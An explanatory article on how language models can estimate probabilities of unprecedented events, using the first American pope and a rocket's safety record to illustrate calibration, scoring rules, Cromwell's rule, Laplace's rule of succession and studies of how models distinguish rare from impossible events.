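# How language models should estimate the probability of events never seen in their training data

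## What it means for an event to be unseen

An *unseen event* is one with no instance in a language model's training data. It may never have happened, or it may have happened after the *training cutoff*, the date after which the data holds little or nothing. A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, but people also use it to forecast. They ask how likely a war or a market crash is, and the model gives a percentage. Some of these questions concern unseen events. Statisticians and philosophers worked on the probability of such events long before language models existed. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the probability of an outcome on the next trial after a run of trials, is an early attempt. Language models add another difficulty, because it is not obvious which of a model's outputs counts as its probability.

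On 8 May 2025, the cardinals elected the first American pope, Robert Prevost of Chicago. Edelstein (2025) counts him, as Leo XIV, as the 267th pope. In late April, the record of 266 popes with no American among them had looked like decisive evidence that the next pope would not be American either. CNN (2025) reported that the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket had put Prevost's chances at between 1% and 2%.

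The fact that no American had ever been pope was weak evidence about Robert Prevost's chances in 2025. About 250 of the 266 previous popes took office before the United States existed, so their elections carry no information about how cardinals treat American candidates. No Filipino had been pope either, yet bettors made the Filipino cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle one of the two favourites. Press coverage, standing in the church, and arguments about what the cardinals wanted separated Tagle from Prevost. Silver (2025), in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, recalls one such argument, from a scholar who told Axios that an American pope would give the United States even more influence than it already has. With hindsight, Silver thinks this was backwards, since the church might want more influence on the United States.

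### Four kinds of unseen event

An event missing from the training data is often new only in its wording. No text describes the chance that one particular driver, who bought insurance this morning, will crash within a year, but insurers hold records on thousands of similar drivers. The missing data on this one driver matters fairly little. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, guess that such estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of past data. Events that look much stranger can also resemble past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but which a forecaster could class with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

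An event may also be unseen because it happened after the training cutoff, as the election of Pope Leo XIV did for a model whose data ends in 2024. Evidence of the event exists but the model lacks it, so a web search helps more than statistical estimation. People who test forecasters face the opposite problem, because a model trained on text written after the conclave can simply recall the result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) calls this parametric leakage, and defines a forecast as a probability given only the information available before the decision date.

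Narayanan and Kapoor give human extinction caused by AI as an example of an event with no past instances and no comparable cases. They consider proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and find that none is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Some other events have no recorded instances but do have comparable cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency.

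Finally, the outcome may be missing from everyone's list of possibilities. Prevost is only a partial example, because Silver found his name on the candidate lists of Time, the BBC and the New York Times, but not on those of the Washington Post, The Ringer or USA Today. A forecaster who divided 100% among the Post's candidates would have given the actual winner a probability of zero. When an outcome is on no list at all, forecasters have no description of it, so they can estimate at most the probability of "something else".

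One event can fall under several of these headings, depending on who is asking and when. In April 2025, the election of an American pope was unprecedented, and it was missing from some readers' lists of possible outcomes. For a model that someone consults today, it is only an event after the training cutoff.

### Three readings of a model's probability

A *token probability* is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text coming next, such as the token (a word or word fragment) "Yes" after a question. A *stated probability* is the figure the model writes out, such as "3%". One can also ask the model the same question a few hundred times and measure the share of "yes" answers. If the answer is one word and the sampling settings are unaltered, that share approaches the token probability as the number of calls grows. The way a model generates text does not force either the share or the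 token probability to match the stated probability.

A language model can assign a rare outcome a much higher probability than the one stated in its prompt. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5% and asked it for a flip. The model assigned a probability of 67.8% to the token "Heads". It correctly named the type and parameters of most of the distributions it failed to sample from. Larger models without special training did no better on a set of 100 further distributions.

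Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same thing by counting samples. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, yet when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. For some target distributions, the model favoured its first choice by more than a million to one, so even the provider's maximum randomness setting would not have helped. Later training stages, which teach a model to follow instructions, seem to make this worse. In OLMo-2, a model family with public intermediate versions, the average distance from the target (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.236 to 0.442 over three such stages.

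A model that always gives its most likely answer would return "no" in all 200 calls, whether the event's probability was 2% or 20%. Even a perfect sampler would give imprecise estimates here, because 200 calls produce no "yes" about 37% of the time when the true probability is 0.5%.

Both experiments put the correct distribution in the prompt, so they show that the readings differ but not whether the stated one is right about the world. Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test, on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to supply the distribution itself. The distribution it stated when asked directly differed from the real survey results by 0.22 on the same scale, compared with 0.46 for the distribution pooled from simulated respondents' answers.

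That favours the stated probability, but other work points the other way. In tests of small models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above actual accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence in the token probabilities for the same questions. Token probabilities are hardly solid ground either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text in front of them. The average token score went from 14.9% to 73.2%, and in 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset the change reversed which measure looked better calibrated. (These two studies concern whether an answer to a quiz-type question is correct. How far the results carry over to forecasts is a guess.)

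A language model assigns token probabilities to wordings, and the same state of affairs can be worded in many ways. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses a patient and gives 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". When the prompt is rephrased with the same facts, these become 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for "urgent" is still 60%. The probabilities of synonyms therefore need to be added together first, and the sum then needs to be checked against known cases before it is treated as the probability that the patient is in danger. In Dixon's tests, phrase probabilities handled this way did better than the numbers the same models wrote in their answers. Neither method is best everywhere, though, and forecasting prompts such as those in *Prompt Engineering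 Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) ask for the stated probability, as a number between 0 and 100.

### Terms for judging a forecast

A *base rate* is how often an event occurs among comparable cases. If 30 of 1,000 insured drivers crash in a year, the base rate is 3%. The set of comparable cases is the *reference class*, and the choice of class changes the evidence. Among all popes before Leo XIV, 0 of 266 were American. Among those who took office after 1776, the count is 0 of 16, which is much weaker evidence against an American pope. A *prior* is the probability distribution a forecaster holds before considering the evidence in question. Someone who starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't should move to about 4.8%, because the odds go from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99.

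*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example that about 60 of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 should occur. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Where it rains on one day in ten, a constant forecast of 10% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely. Over 100 days, a forecaster with both might give an 80% chance of rain on ten days, eight of which turn out wet, and a 2% chance on the other ninety, two of which turn out wet.

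Two scores combine these qualities into one number, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 if the event does not happen and 0.9604 if it does. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In base 2, the same forecast scores 0.03 bits if the event does not happen and 5.64 bits if it does. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score is infinite if an event happens after being forecast at 0%.

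### What could make 2% a better answer than 20%

The question is what probability a language model should state, given the text it has learned from and whatever the user supplies. For the American pope, 2% and 20% cannot both be the best answer, but the conclave happened only once, and its result refutes neither. As Silver points out, events with a one or two percent chance do happen, especially when there are dozens of plausible candidates.

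A model's probabilities should at least be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance that the next pope will be Prevost, 1% that he will be any other American, and 2% that he will be an American. A bettor who trades at those prices, with $100 prizes, buys the last bet for $2 and sells the other two for $3. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps $1 whoever becomes pope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out this "Dutch book" argument. It also gives an argument that doesn't involve money, which is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the world turns out. But coherence doesn't determine whether the probability of an American pope should be 2% or 20%, since both are coherent if the model gives the remaining 98% or 80% to "not American".

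A good answer must also use the evidence. It takes account of the weak historical record, the number of American cardinals and the cardinals' likely motives, and it changes when one of these changes. Silver criticised the bettors on these grounds, saying they knew so little about the church that they should have spread their money more widely. Someone could have made that criticism before the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frank Ramsey made the idea more exact by judging a belief by the habit that produced it. He held that if a person infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, the best degree of belief is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

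Once the habit, or method, is what one judges, there is something to count. Imagine a method that produces the same answer to 100 different questions about first-ever events. The averages per question would be:

| Answer to every question | If 2 of the 100 happen | If 20 of the 100 happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Brier 0.020, log 0.14 bits | Brier 0.192, log 1.15 bits |
| 20% | Brier 0.052, log 0.36 bits | Brier 0.160, log 0.72 bits |

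In this sense, 2% can be the better answer even for an event that later happens. Höltgen views all probabilities this way, as outputs of a prediction method, and holds that a single forecast's credibility comes from the method's record. The record doesn't have to be very long to be informative. If a method's forecasts are off by 0.2 on average over a large population of questions, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 questions would show an error below 0.05.

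### The objection that such numbers mean nothing

Some deny that an unprecedented event has a correct probability to estimate, but one argument for this, from Richard von Mises's definition of probability, rules out too much. He defined probability as the limiting frequency in an endless series of trials, and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". The same would seem to hold for the probability of an unprecedented event. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this definition, the phrase is equally meaningless for a billion people, since a billion is still a finite number.

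Narayanan and Kapoor have a more practical worry, that the estimates have no basis a sceptic could check. They cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which, after months of trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* offers a Bayesian explanation for such persistent disagreements. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely under the optimistic and pessimistic views, so it leaves both sides near their priors, whereas each new observation of an asteroid's orbit moves everyone toward the same estimate.

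The usual defense of assigning probabilities to one-off events is that forecasters can have pooled track records. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* considers a team of skilled forecasters who give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. The impeachment is a one-off event, but things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, the figure moves sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number a probability. The essay mentions studies of forecasters' calibration without giving their data, but the argument requires only that such records can exist.

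This seems a sufficient answer to von Mises. It only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that track records have proved invaluable in geopolitics but doubt that the skill transfers. Nobody should believe a forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even if that forecaster has an excellent record on elections. A record supports a new forecast to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones. A familiar kind of event in new wording resembles them closely. For an event with no parallel in history, the nearest available record is the method's performance on other firsts, such as the first American pope, and these may have little in common beyond being firsts. It also takes a very large number of firsts to distinguish a forecaster who estimates the probability of rare events correctly from one who overstates it.

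## Telling the rare from the impossible

Before estimating how likely an event is, a model has to determine whether it can happen at all. It can't do this from the historical record alone. In early 2025, there had never been an American pope or a 300-year-old pope, but only the first was possible. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes attested events as only some of the plausible ones.

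A model that treats a rare event as impossible will assign it 0% and skip the rest of the estimate. The opposite mistake gives an impossible event some of the probability that should go to events that could happen.

### Four categories

Psychologists who study this distinction use four categories, which can be illustrated with ways to chill a drink. Using ice is *probable*, meaning possible and common. Using snow is *improbable*, meaning possible but uncommon. Using fire is *impossible* because it would break a law of nature, although one can imagine a world with other laws where it worked. Using yesterday is *inconceivable* because yesterday is not the kind of thing that can chill a drink in any world.

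For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases like this one. Another set has someone baking a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the four categories. In a second, 50 people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, on a slider coded from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example | Answers matching the researchers' category | Mean likelihood rating |
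|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 46 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4 |

The ratings show where people see a gap, but they are not probabilities, since people don't think there is a 46% chance that a given person washes their hair with detergent. The ratings for impossible and inconceivable phrases were statistically indistinguishable, even though people could sort the same phrases into separate categories. The boundary between improbable and impossible matters most for forecasting, and there people called 7% of the improbable phrases impossible and 12% of the impossible phrases improbable. Some of these errors probably come from ambiguous wording. Hu and colleagues point out that "baking a cake inside a freezer" could describe a dessert like tiramisu. Similarly, a loosely worded forecasting question may describe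 an event that is impossible on one reading and only unlikely on another.

Hu and colleagues then tested five models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3 with 70 billion. They measured the probability each model gave to an ending, such as "fire", after the beginning "chilling a drink using". On average, all five models gave probable endings the highest probability, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words tend to occur together.

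The gaps were modest, though. In the 70-billion-parameter model, after an adjustment for how common the endings are in text, the log probability per token was about 1.4 lower for impossible endings than for improbable ones, which is a factor of about four if the logarithms are natural. Fire is much less than a quarter as likely as snow to chill a drink, so the probability of the phrase can't be used directly as the probability of the event.

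### Where token probabilities mislead

Unlike that experiment, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used sentences designed to mislead the models. It tested several dozen base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each English test used 154 pairs of sentences, one possible and one impossible, that differed in a single word. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table uses endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the...".

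| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Scores across models |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model did worse than chance. A guest could discover a cure and a medication could not, but "medication" fits the topic better. For the same reason, models gave a higher probability to a car being given a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer". This is reasonable for a system that predicts text, since texts about cars mention brakes more than explorers, but it is a poor way to find out what can happen. In Mandarin, models scored between 22% and 50% on the same comparison, with 57 pairs per test.

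Larger models were no better at it. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 17%, while the older Gemma with 7 billion scored 41%. Michaelov and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in their training. Scores on the other comparisons generally improved, but on this one they never rose above chance.

These sentences all put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one. Hu and colleagues would call them inconceivable, so the models failed at a boundary that should have been easy. But Michaelov and colleagues deliberately didn't ask the models any questions. A chatbot might rank the two parking-ticket sentences in the wrong order and still answer correctly when asked whether a brake can write a ticket.

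A more recent test suggests that models now handle ordinary cases easily but have more trouble with context. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) found that, without special context, every model tested always ranked plausible sentences above minimally different implausible ones. The paper also tested contexts that should make an implausible sentence more acceptable, such as an unrealistic scenario or an unusual protagonist. The sentence's probability did not always rise, and it rose less often for the unrealistic scenarios. Forecasting questions about new situations often depend on this kind of adjustment, because a change in the law or a new technology can make previously impossible events possible.

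### Looking inside the model

A model may register that a brake cannot write a ticket even if its token probabilities favour the sentence. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this information in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Their method turns the difference between two categories, say probable and impossible, into a direction among these numbers:

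1. Take two sentences that differ only in category, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven." and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer."
2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record the activations at the final full stop, in one layer. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the second list from the first, number by number. Much of what the sentences share, such as the cake and the grammar, cancels out.
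4. Do the same for many pairs and average the differences. The quirks of single pairs should mostly wash out, leaving a direction that runs from impossible to probable.
5. To classify a new pair, multiply each sentence's activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the larger total counts as the probable one.

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the average difference was (2, −1). A new sentence with activations (4, 1) would get a total of 7, and its partner with activations (1, 3) would get −1, so the first would count as probable.

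Lepori and colleagues used the 70 sets by Hu, Sosa and Ullman to build a direction for each of the six pairs of categories. They chose the layer by building directions from part of the data and testing them on the rest. Then they tried the directions on three other collections of sentences, including impossibilities of a different kind (someone about to be born with two wings) and the sentences with misleading related words. In models with 2 billion parameters or more, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probabilities for every pair of categories that could be tested. The directions were also reliable on the sentences with misleading related words, where the probabilities were systematically wrong. Results for smaller models were mixed, and the probabilities sometimes did better.

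They also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For staying awake for 5 hours, 5 days and 5 years, the predictions from Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters were 94%, 67% and 25%. The actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%, so the prediction for 5 years was much too high. Predictions from the same model's sentence probabilities were 59%, 63% and 60%, which did not distinguish the three cases. The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because their predictions used three measurements per sentence and the others used one.

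A model can therefore contain knowledge that its token probabilities don't reflect. It is harder to establish whether the model uses that knowledge, because a pattern that researchers find inside it might play no part in producing the output. Lepori and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that the model does use it. When they added the direction for impossibility to the activations of a small Gemma 2 model, its continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from words like "spoon" to phrases like "new song".

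Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found a similar gap in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The model's written labels, reduced to the same two groups, reached 0.67. The model labeled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee warns that these results don't establish that the model has a single concept of impossibility, or that the signal the classifier detected causes the model's answers.

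The information can also be missing from a chat model's written answers. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave 11 such models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer. Along a direction in the activations, a random unanswerable question scored higher than a random answerable one about 94% of the time, on average. Yet the models often answered the unanswerable questions, for example by giving 0 for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

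All of these are open models, since the method requires access to activations, and most are small by current standards. The studies don't show how large the gap is in the strongest models of late 2026. Someone using a chatbot can't inspect its activations but can ask whether the event is possible, and what would have to be true for it to happen, before asking for a number. This seems worth doing, though Du and Hu's results suggest that the chatbot's answers won't always reflect what its activations encode.

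### Mentions are not occurrences

Even a perfect model of text would misjudge how often things happen if it treated each mention as an occurrence. People write about what is surprising or important and leave out what everyone knows, a distortion called reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured it in about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". Phrases for plane crashes appeared more than twice as often as phrases for motorcycle crashes (603,933 times versus 269,158), although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

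Text therefore contains too many unlikely events and too few likely ones, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests this is one reason models separated the two poorly. The problem may shrink as models grow. Writers rarely mention a colour that readers would expect, and earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked very large models of the time, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects and found that they overcame some of it. The models that Hu and colleagues tested also ranked probable events above improbable ones, the opposite of what reporting bias alone would produce. Neither result shows that a model can recover real frequencies, such as the ratio of motorcycle crashes to plane crashes.

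When the training data never mentions an event, the strength of the evidence that it never happened depends on how newsworthy it would have been. Reporters would have covered an American pope, so the lack of any such report before 2025 was excellent evidence that there hadn't been one (though not that there couldn't be). The lack of reports of a dull event is much weaker evidence. Gordon and Van Durme note that people rarely mention trivial facts, even unusual ones such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. A mention doesn't show that something is possible either, because the text includes fiction. Hu and colleagues give the example of an unfinished sentence about a wizard who plucks a scale from his fire-breathing..., where "dragon" is a very likely next word even though dragons do not exist.

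### Why the answer should almost never be 0

Even when an event seems impossible, a model should give it a probability above 0 unless it is logically impossible, like the election of a married bachelor. Similarly, a model should give a probability of 1 only to what is logically certain. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

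The reason is in Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Under Bayes' rule, a model that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 0 must keep it at 0, however strong the evidence for it. Suppose a user asks whether some first-ever event happened last week and supplies a news report that is 1,000 times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. A model that starts at one in a million should move to about 0.1% after this report, 50% after a second of the same strength, and 99.9% after a third. These figures assume that the reports are independent, but news outlets often copy each other. Chatbots sometimes deny real news from after their training cutoff, and a prior at or very near 0 would produce that behaviour.

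Chilling a drink with fire breaks a law of nature but involves no logical contradiction, so under Cromwell's rule its probability shouldn't be 0. The forecaster may be wrong about the law or may have misread the question, as with the cake in the freezer. A stricter version of the rule forbids 0 even for statements of logic and arithmetic, because people make mistakes there too. How small the probability should be depends largely on how likely such mistakes are. If a user asks for the probability of an inconceivable event, such as someone chilling a drink with yesterday, the useful response is to ask what they meant.

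The word "impossible" in a model's answer can't safely replace a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that human respondents and 19 models assign to such words. Most of the models gave higher probabilities than people did for "unlikely" and "improbable", and GPT-5.4 nano's figures for "impossible" varied widely when the prompt asked for an explanation.

A standard language model's token probabilities always satisfy Cromwell's rule, because the model's final step gives every token a probability above zero. The probabilities a model states in its answers can break the rule, and the answer format can force an error. If a prompt asks for a whole-number percentage, a model that puts an event at one in a million must answer either 0%, which breaks the rule, or 1%, which is 10,000 times its estimate.

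## Estimating from a record with no occurrences

Once a forecaster accepts that an event can happen, the simplest evidence about its probability is how many times it could have happened and didn't. Suppose a rocket has flown 40 times without a loss, and someone asks a language model how likely a loss is on flight 41. The observed frequency is 0 out of 40, but 0% would be a bad answer because a rocket with a true loss rate of 1% would still complete 40 flights safely about 67% of the time, and one with a 5% loss rate would do so about 13% of the time. Many loss rates fit the record, so the estimate depends partly on how plausible each one was before the first launch.

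### The rule of succession

Laplace's *rule of succession* starts from a uniform prior, which treats every loss rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Call the unknown loss rate p. The uniform prior has a density of 1 at every value of p.
2. If the flights are independent once p is fixed, the probability of n flights without a loss is (1 − p)^n.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the density after those flights is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The area under this curve is 1/(n + 1), so the density itself is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n.
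4. The probability of a loss on the next flight is the average of p under this density, which comes to 1/(n + 2).

For the rocket, this is 1/42, or 2.4%. If s of the n flights had ended in a loss, the same steps would give (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Thomas Bayes's original version of the problem gives the same answer without calculus. Someone rolls a ball along a table and notes where it stops. Its distance from the left edge represents the loss rate. They then roll 40 more balls and count a loss whenever one stops to the left of the first. If none does, the 41 balls lie in a row with the first ball at the far left. The next ball can stop in any of 42 places, one at each end of the row and 40 between neighbours. All 42 are equally likely, and only the place at the far left would count as a loss, so the probability of a loss is 1/42.

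The average in step 4 differs from the most plausible loss rate, though the two are easy to confuse. After 40 safe flights, the density is highest at p = 0, so a model that reported the most plausible rate would answer 0%. The average is above 0% because it includes the higher rates, under which flight 41 could fail.

The uniform prior belongs to a larger family, the *Beta distributions*. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and safe flights only change the second exponent. After n trials without the event, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the probability of the event on the next trial is

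a / (a + b + n)

We can think of a and b as the numbers of imaginary losses and imaginary safe flights that the forecaster adds to the record. Laplace's rule adds one of each. The ratio a/(a + b) is the probability of a loss on the first flight, and the prior carries as much weight as a + b real flights.

### Five numbers for one rocket

| Method | a and b | Result after 40 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
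| Laplace | 1 and 1 | 1/42 = 2.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5/41 = 1.2% |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | 0/40 = 0% |
| 1 in 20 for the first flight | 1 and 19 | 1/60 = 1.7% |
| Rule of three | none | upper bound of about 3/40 = 7.5% |

Laplace's 2.4% suits someone who knows nothing about rockets except that flights can succeed or fail. His rule also involves an arbitrary choice, because it starts from a uniform distribution over loss rates, which isn't uniform over other descriptions of the same uncertainty, such as odds. The Jeffreys prior gives the same answer whichever description the forecaster uses, but it still puts the chance of a loss on the first flight at 50%.

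The Haldane prior adds no imaginary flights, so it always returns the observed frequency. This is reasonable for a record that contains both losses and safe flights. With no losses, it gives 0%, which breaks Cromwell's rule. The result also isn't a valid probability distribution, because the area under the density near p = 0 is infinite, even after 40 safe flights.

The fourth row is for someone with evidence from outside the record. Suppose about one in 20 comparable rockets was lost on its first flight. A prior with a = 1 and b = 19 gives an estimate of 5% before any flights and 1.7% after 40 safe ones.

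The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the loss rates that are reasonably consistent with the record, not a probability for flight 41. If the true rate were 7.2%, there would be only a 5% chance of 40 safe flights in a row. After n safe flights, 3/n approximates this limit when n is above about 30, so statisticians would report a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3/40, or 7.5%. This may be useful to an insurer who wants to know how high the loss rate could plausibly be, but a model that gives 7.5% as its forecast has made a mistake. Under Laplace's prior, the chance that the loss rate is even that high is about 4%. The rule works better as a check on other answers. A forecast of 20% for flight 41, for example, would need strong evidence from outside the record, such as a serious defect that engineers have just found.

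Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next m flights are all safe after n safe flights is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 40, the chance that the next 100 flights are all safe is 41/141, so the chance of at least one loss is 71%. A model that treats 1/42 as a known loss rate and compounds it over 100 flights will get 91%. This is too high because the loss rate is uncertain, and the estimate should fall as safe flights accumulate. If the next 50 flights are safe, the estimate for the flight after them should be well below 1/42.

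### What counts as a trial

A rocket flight is a natural trial, since it starts, ends, and either results in a loss or doesn't. Wars and earthquakes can start at any moment, so to use Laplace's rule for them, forecasters have to divide time into trials, and how they divide it affects the answer.

The effect is largest when there is no record yet. With n = 0 the rule gives the event a 50% chance in the first trial, whether a trial is a day or a century. If a forecaster treats the first year of a new bridge as one trial, the rule gives a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse that year. The estimate for the year rises to 92% if the trials are months and 99.7% if they are days.

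Some of the problem remains after evidence comes in. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine seismologists in a region with no recorded earthquakes for a decade, who want to know whether the next decade will be quiet too. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that it will be. Another counts ten years as ten trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Shorter trials bring the answer closer to 50%. Both seismologists have the same evidence, but they started with different priors. Before any observations, a uniform prior for each decade implies a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade, while a uniform prior for each year implies a 1/11 chance.

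Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that the record would be just as probable with its trials in any other order. A forecaster can reduce the record to two counts only if this is true. Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose the manufacturer fitted a new engine after flight 30. The first 30 flights still provide some evidence about flight 41, since much of the rocket is the same, but less than the last ten do. One crude solution is to count each of the old flights as half a flight. With the prior of 1 in 20, this raises the estimate from 1.7% to 1/45, or 2.2%. The forecaster has to choose the weight, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether it should be a half or a quarter.

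A steady trend can distort an estimate more than a single change. Decades of failed attempts at powered flight were poor evidence about the chance of success in 1903, because engines and wings had been improving. The estimate from Laplace's rule falls after every failure, even while the true probability may be rising.

The forecaster must also decide where the record starts. Applied to all 266 popes before Leo XIV, Laplace's rule gives a 1/268 chance (0.4%) that the next one is American. Applied to the 16 who took office after 1776, it gives 1/18 (5.6%). The later start is better, just as a record for nuclear war should begin only once two countries had nuclear weapons. (Choosing a start is a special case of choosing a reference class, which is harder when there is no obvious record to begin with.)

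### Why the rule tends to give too much

Tom Davidson, who studied such rules to forecast advanced AI, argues that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the probability of unprecedented events. In 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, it would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50%. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a new skyscraper in London, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. People had good reasons to reject both figures at the time, because great powers go to war much less often than every other year and engineers design buildings to be much safer than that, but the uniform prior leaves those reasons out. Davidson thinks the resulting bias is most obvious at the start but remains once there is a record.

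Davidson's remedy is to choose the probability for the first trial directly, using reference classes if there are any and common sense otherwise. If that probability is 1/M, the estimate after n trials without the event is 1/(M + n). For nuclear war, he suggests looking at how often all-out wars have begun between the two most powerful countries, and uses 1 in 50 per year as an illustration. There was no nuclear war in the 76 years from 1950 to 2025, so the estimate for 2026 is 1/126, or 0.8%, compared with 1/78, or 1.3%, under Laplace's rule.

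This also largely solves the problem of days and centuries. Anyone who thinks the chance was 1 in 50 for the first year should think it was about 1 in 600 for the first month. Starting from 1 in 600 and counting 912 months without a nuclear war again gives a 0.8% chance of one in the next 12 months.

The first-trial probability doesn't settle everything, because different values of a and b can produce it. A chance of 1 in 20 for the rocket's first flight could come from a = 1 and b = 19, but also from 0.5 and 9.5 or from 2 and 38. According to Sevilla and Erdil, Davidson mostly sets a to 1 for convenience, and argues that the choice matters little when the first-trial probability is small. They find this part of the method less well motivated. The rocket shows when it matters:

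| First-flight probability | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.093% | 0.096% | 0.098% |

In the second row, the prior is worth at least 500 flights, so 40 more hardly change the estimate. In the first row, it is worth between 10 and 40 flights, and the choice of a changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5. A forecaster in that position should probably give a range, or at least avoid a figure as precise as 1.7%.

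Davidson's "usually" seems right only because of which events people ask about. For an event that is more likely than not on the first trial, such as a new car getting its first scratch within ten years, Laplace's rule gives too low a probability. But people mostly ask forecasters about wars, collapses and disasters, which they often have good reason to think are rare.

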